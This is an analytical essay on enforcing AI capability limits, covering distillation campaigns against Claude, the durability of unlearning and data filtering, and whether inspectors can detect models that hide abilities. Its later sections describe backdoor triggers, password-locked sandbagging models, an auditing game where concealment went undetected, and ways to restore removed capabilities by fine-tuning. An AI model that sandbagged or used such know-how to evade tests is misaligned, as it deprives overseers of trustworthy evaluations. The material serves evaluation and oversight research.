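Most of the public evidence about output copying comes from companies that say rivals copied their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns in February 2026. Lawfare notes that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic reported much larger numbers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

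Anthropic first noticed tens of thousands of very similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It then linked the accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical data, and in some cases through evidence from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

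In June Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five. The daily averages below are each count divided by the length of its period.

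| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1,600,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. The rise since February may also partly reflect better detection, because Anthropic can only count the campaigns it finds.

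The September report also describes copying that is harder for a provider to recognise. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. These requests came from real people doing real work, so they would have looked more like ordinary use. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, so it could train a student model without contacting Anthropic.

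A treaty might limit cyber skills, and Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy them from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, before releasing its own GLM 5.3. Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. The safeguards helped, but overall protection was only as strong as that of the least protected capable model. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

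### The American advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) believe that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. In their joint advisory, published on 8 September, the US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

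In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but their list of the models DeepSeek copied in that period includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state or the list is wrong. The error doesn't disprove the campaign, which Anthropic describes separately, but it's a reason to be cautious about the advisory's other details, since the agencies publish little of the evidence behind them.

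The agencies recommend that companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. They also recommend that companies compare records with each other, because a copier can spread its requests over several providers. Finally, they suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

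Detection still has limits. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that American companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that stricter controls make their products harder to use. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy organisation SCSP, adds that a customer's use of a reseller doesn't by itself prove distillation.

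### What China and the companies reply

In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by copying Claude Fable 5, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but defended the practice, arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

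The ministry answered the September advisory in similar terms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral, common technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson also said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength but said she hadn't read the specific reports.

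The point about American companies has some support. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, discusses Inkling, a Western model whose makers learned from Moonshot's Kimi. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about permission. A capability can pass to a student model whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed, so an inspector would have to consider both cases.

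Moonshot's Randy Xia replied to Kratsios with a joke that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so training a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But 1 July was when Fable returned to the market. The US government had restricted the model on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, so it was available for some time before that. Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

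Even with the extra weeks, the claim about Fable and K3 looks doubtful. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for it, and Lambert thinks Fable probably came too late to affect K3. The US agencies repeated the claim in September. Anthropic's report that month attributes millions of exchanges to Moonshot, but in the one instance it breaks down by model, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to the Opus models. Moonshot may well have copied Claude without having copied Fable in time for K3.

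### How much the copying contributed

The US agencies and Anthropic think distillation explains much of China's progress. In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefit can accumulate, because a company that copies existing abilities starts from a better position when it develops new ones.

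Beren, who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, considers the effect of distillation oversold. He argues that copied answers mostly give a model a good start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which a company has to do with its own model. DeepSeek had already trained one version of R1 to reason without any copied examples, though less efficiently. Beren also compares distillation to how Western companies pay human experts to write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but he suspects they use models because they are much cheaper.

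Lambert takes a position in between. He estimates that the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training, so the campaigns yielded enough to make a real difference. But he regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' later-stage training. More data from a better teacher model can even make a student model worse, and finding out which data helps is itself a research problem. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as companies do more reinforcement learning.

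SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the copied material, and only the companies concerned could do that with their own models.

The dispute about China's overall progress matters less for a capability limit than it seems, because both Beren and Lambert accept that copied answers help a model get started on new tasks. Lambert expects the largest benefit when a model enters a field where its developer is behind. A dangerous skill that a developer has never trained for would often fall in such a field. Blocking access to a teacher model would then slow the developer down, but a developer with enough expertise and computing power could still produce the skill without one.

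### How long a restriction holds

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long a restriction on closed models can last. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind in general capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October. The two estimates use different tests and models, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

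If open models stay six or seven months behind, by about October or November they would match the cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview showed in April. Such abilities have already spread to GLM 5.3. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

These delays reflect everything that helps open-weight developers catch up, including their own research, more computing power, published methods and distillation, so they don't measure how much longer catching up would take if nobody copied. They also start when a company releases a closed model, although the company may have had the capability for months by then.

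A distilled copy of a closed model can lack the original's safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial abilities with weaker limits on their use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the testers' offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks. A closed model's owner can add safeguards later or shut the model down, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

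A rule that covers only closed models may thus restrict a capability for less than a year. To restrict it for longer, governments would have to test open-weight models before release and, if a model fails, either forbid its release or require the developer to remove the capability first.

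## Whether a removed capability is really gone

If a model fails a test, its developer can try to remove the prohibited capability and submit the model again. The inspector then has to find out whether the capability is gone or only harder to reach. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. It also matters for a closed model whose owner may later want the capability back.

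### Why a low score is ambiguous

Models can fail a test on biological weapons for different reasons. One may have the knowledge but refuse to answer because its developer trained it to decline dangerous requests. Another may answer incorrectly because later training has blocked its use of what it learned. A third may never have been trained on the material. An inspector who looks only at the answers would score all three near zero.

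OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and gave it more practice in biology, and the copy scored higher than human experts, who got 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

Suppressed knowledge is harder to distinguish from ignorance, as a simplified model of a four-choice test shows. Suppose each wrong answer gets a score of 0 and the right answer to question i gets

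zᵢ = g·kᵢ,

where kᵢ is how strongly the weights store the relevant fact and g is the strength of a connection that carries all facts on this subject to the output. The chance of a right answer is exp(zᵢ)/(exp(zᵢ) + 3).

| Model | g | kᵢ | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 98% |
| Suppressed | 0 | 5 | 25% |
| Never learned | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Neither of the last two models does better than guessing. But training the suppressed model on a few questions raises g, which all the facts share. If g recovers to 0.5, the chance of a right answer rises to 80% on every question, including those not used in training. Training the ignorant model on the same questions raises kᵢ only for the facts in those questions. An inspector can therefore distinguish the two cases by training a copy of a model on some of the removed material and testing it on the rest. Real models have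 no single g, so in practice the difference is one of degree.

### How unlearning works, and how briefly it holds

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. A simple version adjusts the weights to reduce

L = L_retain − λ·L_forget,

where each L measures how badly the model predicts that collection and λ sets how strongly the training pushes it to forget. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the text to forget, while the first term protects everything else. If λ is too large, the model loses unrelated abilities as well. The formula also rewards any change that makes the predictions worse, and blocking access to a fact can do that as well as erasing it.

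Circuit breaking, a newer method, trains a model to change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training moves the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old values, while keeping those for harmless text the same. This should disrupt how the model processes the forbidden subject.

Neither approach has proved durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and find that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. A step is one update of the weights. In their own experiments, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, so 500 would take less than an hour. To explain why, they quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability intact.

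The further training doesn't have to be about the forbidden subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore restore a capability by accident, with neither it nor the original developer intending to break the rule.

### Leaving the material out of training

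Data filtering removes unwanted material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how well this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They began with 24,453 documents on such subjects and had a language model extract key terms from them. A program then flagged every document in the training text that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final stage and put back those it judged harmless, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

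The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

On the original multiple-choice test, someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. An inspector who used it could have mistaken such a shortcut for knowledge and raised a false alarm. To fix this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

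The filtered models also substantially resisted further training of about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects these tests miss. They also tried teaching models false biology instead of withholding accurate biology, but this added little protection and often raised the filtered models' scores.

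### When someone supplies the missing information

Filtering fails if the user gives the model the information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. When they put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could find such a paper itself.

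Circuit-broken models showed the opposite pattern and often failed even when given the answer. This gives an inspector another clue about how a developer removed a capability, because a model that never learned a subject can usually use information supplied to it, while a circuit-broken model often can't. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better than either alone, but no model withstood further training and supplied information together.

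A model whose weights lack dangerous information may comply with a capability limit on its own but not when it has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. They also suggest that a company with a closed model could put the weakness to use by leaving sensitive biology out of the weights and letting only trusted researchers connect the model to a library that contains it.

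### How far the filtering result reaches

The models were small, at 6.9 billion weights, and weaker than other open models of their size. The test covered knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science it did learn. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

The further training was also small by a government's standards. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and less than a third as many as the earlier example of eight chips running for a day and a half, which used a billion. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck, and note that the collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That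 price would stop many individuals, but a state with a weapons laboratory could afford it and might already have better material.

Filtering may also work better for some capabilities than for others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The ability to break into networks fits neither description well, because much of it comes from ordinary programming.

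### Copying a model without the capability

If a developer discovers a dangerous capability only after training, filtering the training data means retraining from scratch. Distillation, a technique for copying capabilities from one model to another, may let the developer remove the dangerous one while keeping some of the original work. The developer first suppresses the capability in the finished model, then trains a new model on its answers. The new model learns only from those answers, so knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but is not expressed has no obvious way to reach it.

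Lee and colleagues tested distillation as a way to remove capabilities in 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues call this work a proof of concept and say it reached conclusions similar to theirs about how durable such a removal can be. But the largest student model had only 500 million weights, about a fourteenth as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the further training to restore the capability stopped after 500 steps. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a determined developer could recover from a large model.

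A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model may already have the capability, or might pick up traces of it from seemingly unrelated data, as in the owl experiment. Starting from random weights avoids both problems but requires far more training than the distillation runs described earlier.

### Measuring what a model could become

A tester can try to bring out as much of a capability as possible and measure the result, instead of asking whether the capability is gone. OpenAI did this in 2025, before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

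It was easy to reduce the refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored a point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, so it took the results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

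Cyber skills hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed because it managed its time and tools badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. In 2026, models began completing much harder networks, so the low scores of 2025 are weak evidence about open models now, though the method is still useful.

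The study also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. The amount removed may explain the difference. If a fact appears in 200 documents, halving the collection leaves 100 chances to learn it, while a filter that catches 99% leaves two. So a developer could truthfully declare that it had removed half its hazardous material, and its model could still be just as capable.

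OpenAI was testing its own product, and the researchers list reasons they may have underestimated the danger. They had little training material, used simple tools and didn't try restoring the text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so they may have underestimated those models too. An inspector could use the same method with a larger budget and people the developer hadn't chosen.

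### What happened to Kimi's hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 trained with much more compute in the later stages.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, had three attempts, and succeeded if it could run code of its choice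 on the target.

The scores appear in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved on a 21-task test.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

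All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, although a larger test could produce the same figures. If there were 21, removing the security data lowered the model's score by two tasks. If the results are independent, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about a third of the time even if the removal had no effect. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

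An inspector could conclude more firmly that about five sixths of the improvement remained after the security data was removed. The new training would have raised the score by 57 points without the cuts, and it still raised the score by 48 with them. Transfer learning from ordinary programming would explain why so much remained. The cuts also came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned, because K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights.

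Other tests confirm that the capability is still there. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, had scored the older K3 at 32% on the ExploitBench test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

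Moonshot aimed for less than a capability limit would require. Maier reports that the company wanted to avoid extending what the most capable models can do in cyber attacks, and that it argued for spreading such skills gradually because defenders need them too. It succeeded by its own measure, since the released model scores below DeepSeek's. But under a rule that forbids open models to write working attacks unaided, an inspector would have to fail a model that succeeds on four tasks in five. If the rule instead allowed scores up to 85%, the inspector would have approved the released version and rejected the other, although both can clearly write working attacks unaided.

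Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how quickly further training would restore the lost ability. If a few hundred training steps on public security exercises were enough, someone who wanted to misuse the model could restore the ability in an afternoon.

### What a declaration of removal should contain

A developer who claims to have removed a capability should first say how. If the developer filtered the training data, it should record what the filter looked for, how much it removed, and at which stages of training. The record should also name any earlier model whose weights the developer started from and any teacher model whose answers it trained on, since the capability may have come from either. Inspectors could check parts of the record by re-running some of the training, as Shavit proposed for compute limits.

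To check the filter, inspectors would have to search the training text for the forbidden subject, which requires access that a company may not want to give. Reading a random sample wouldn't be enough. Suppose the text contains 500 million documents, and inspectors read 30,000 without finding one that the filter should have caught. They could be 95% confident that the filter missed no more than about 0.01% of the documents in the text. But that could still be 50,000 documents, twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models.

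The declaration also needs a relearning test. Testers would train a copy of the model on part of the removed material, test it on the rest, and record how much training it takes to reach a chosen score. They could then calculate

R = training needed by the treated model / training needed by a model that never saw the material.

If the treated model needs 2 million tokens and the ignorant one needs 200 million, their ratio R is 0.01, and most of the knowledge is probably still there. If R is close to 1, the removal is about as good, on this test, as never having had the knowledge. Training an ignorant model of frontier size for comparison would be very expensive, so testers would probably have to use pairs of smaller models and estimate from those.

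Developers should report the result along with how hard testers tried to restore the capability, including the number of tokens, the computing budget, the quality of the material and who did the training. These details let others check a claim such as "withstood 300 million tokens of expert text" and later exceed it, which they cannot do if the developer only says "removed". The effort should match what the party that might break the rule could do. Two chips for 17 hours may be a fair test of what a hobbyist could do with a downloaded model, but a test aimed at a government would need at least the budget of the gpt-oss study. Testers should also give the model search tools and relevant documents. Since better recovery methods may appear, the declaration should be dated and the tests repeated.

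Finally, the developer would have to account for the versions it made before the removal. Moonshot, for example, may still have the version that scored 90.5%, and deleting that file in front of an inspector would not rule out other copies.

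## Whether tests can find a capability that a model conceals

Failures on a test can't prove that a model lacks a capability, but enough of them limit how often it could succeed under the same conditions. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a higher success rate is implausible after n failures. After 300 failures without a success, an inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a low rate may be harmful, because someone who runs a model 10,000 times at a 1% success rate can expect 100 successes.

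The bound also doesn't cover conditions that the inspector never tried. Suppose a developer has trained a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible phrases. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. 300 ordinary questions would all fail to reveal the ability, and the inspector would still calculate a bound of 1%.

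### Planted behaviours in theory

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a secret input, called the trigger. An inspector who has the weights can sometimes find clues to the trigger in them. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that classifiers can contain planted backdoors that no efficient method can find.

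Other theoretical results favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that a developer teaches a model only through examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. Suppose the developer needs 5,000 examples to teach the rule. A defender with the weights and 5,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and learn the rule too. The developer therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn in this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this prediction.

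An inspector would rarely have labelled examples of the trigger, as that defender does, because collecting them requires knowing the trigger. Kaneko treats detecting whether a backdoor exists as a separate problem, which the proof doesn't solve. The proof also doesn't cover rules that enter the weights by other routes, and a model's owner controls every route.

Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, shows that a defender can sometimes remove a planted behaviour without finding it. The work draws on a property called random self-reducibility, which lets someone calculate the answer for one input from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. As an invented example, suppose a model should multiply a number by 5 and give the remainder after division by 101, but someone has planted a wrong answer for the number 37. For this function,

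f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r, with all results taken as remainders. A user who wants f(37) picks r = 20 at random and asks the model for f(57), which is 83, and f(20), which is 100. The difference is −17, or 84 as a remainder, and that is the correct answer. The user never asked about 37, so the planted answer had no effect. With a random r, the chance that either question hits the planted input is at most 2 in 101, and repeating the calculation with new values of r makes an error less likely still.

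The method needs a task with suitable mathematical structure, and breaking into a network has no known structure of that kind. The method protects users from whoever made the model, but an owner who planted the behaviour could keep running the original weights. It would therefore help an inspector only if everyone had to use the treated version.

### Models that researchers lock with a password

To test a detector, researchers need models they know are concealing a capability. They usually make these by password-locking, or training a model to do worse unless its input contains a password. If a locked model scores 30% without the password and 70% with it, the researchers know it is hiding 40 percentage points of ability. They can then check whether testers who don't have the password detect the concealment.

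Testers can use the password to confirm that a locked model still has the ability, which distinguishes it from a model that has lost the skill. But a locked model holds back automatically, because it was trained to. A model that held back because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, since testers might see that reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to their methods. Results with locked models therefore may not fully apply to other kinds of concealment.

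### An auditing game with five models

Researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI ran the most realistic published trial of these detectors (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The trial was a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were concealing an ability, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

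Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Without their passwords, Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges. The other three models had no hidden capabilities, though the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look like a larger one.

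To keep the contest fair, the rules required a concealing model to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test, and allowed a harmless model to score at most 5 points below the model it came from. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time and could question the models and examine their activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train them. The percentages in the table are the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be concealing something.

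| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealing, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealing, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The team had relied mainly on reading answers and on prompts meant to bring out hidden ability, but irrelevant prompts improved some harmless models just as much as those prompts did. The team suspected Yew because it did worse than they expected from a model of its apparent size.

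In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained a model on one correct solution per test, written by Claude, and then measured its score again. Cedar improved by about as much as it had been hiding, so the team identified it. The team also lowered its estimate of the chance that Maple was hiding a capability to just under 50%, the threshold for clearing a model. But it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, and it wrongly cleared Oak. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would on average.

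The score slightly understates the method, because the researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, which they think would have exposed it. The team may also have exaggerated its estimates, since the rules required at least 90% for a concealing model and at most 50% for a harmless one. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the team caught one of two concealing models and raised no false alarms. Ten models and one blue team are too few to calculate a general detection rate, but the game shows that a careful team with weeks to work can clear a model that is concealing a capability.

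### Why removing concealment is easier than detecting it

One correct demonstration restored the full performance of both Cedar and Oak on the tests where they had held back. The blue team didn't need to know the password or even whether the model was concealing anything.

Some harmless models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the ordinary small Llama that the blue team used for comparison gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. A large improvement after training could therefore mean that a model had been concealing an ability, that ordinary testing had understated its ability, or that it had learned something new from the training.

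Detecting concealment requires telling these explanations for a low score apart, and testers will sometimes report concealment that isn't there and miss concealment that is. Removing concealment is easier because testers only have to make sure that no model performs below its ability. That is often all an inspector needs to enforce a capability limit. If a lightly trained copy of a model can break into a network, the model is too close to the limit, whatever caused its earlier low score.

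But training can also overstate what a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35, which means that much of the demonstration's gain wasn't ability the lock had concealed. An agreement would have to set how much training inspectors may use, or owners would complain that the inspectors had created the capability. It would still need detection, but only to decide whether a party that submitted a model with a hidden capability had tried to deceive anyone.

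### What answers alone can reveal

Owners would most easily accept an inspector who can only send questions and read answers, because this arrangement gives the least access. Asking the model directly is the simplest method, but it doesn't work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Two ordinary Llama models falsely confessed, one on three questions and the other on six, though three other ordinary models never did. Cedar denied that it was password-locked.

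*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone guessing on four-choice questions gets about a quarter of them right. On 100 questions, a guesser has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer right, so a score that low suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Language models don't seem to fake ignorance by avoiding right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), small models told to do badly did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 conditions. One of them mostly chose answers in certain positions on the list, which gives a score close to chance if the right answers are evenly spread across positions.

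The pattern of right and wrong answers can be more informative than the score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), uses a formula from human testing for the chance that a model passes a question:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a model with θ = 0 and two questions with a = 1.5, an easy one with b = −2 and a hard one with b = 2. The model has a 91% chance of passing only the easy question and a 0.2% chance of passing only the hard one. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is so unlikely that an inspector should look more closely.

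Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their questions on up to 192 models, then told models to behave differently on selected questions. Their method flagged at least 80% of these cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught far fewer models that changed their behaviour on every question, because a model that is uniformly weaker has the same pattern of results as an ordinary weak model. An inspector could detect this by comparing the result with an older score, if a trustworthy one exists. The questions tested how models respond to harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on tests of ability.

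*Same Question, Different Lies* asks a model the same question in several wordings and measures how much the answers differ. A model that really can't do a task tends to go wrong in similar ways each time, whereas one that is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, has to choose how to fail and may choose differently each time. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that this kind of check caught 67% of sandbagging cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

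The same study shows that a good result can be misleading. Another detector, which classified the text of answers, caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, and in the first test this matched whether the answer was dishonest.

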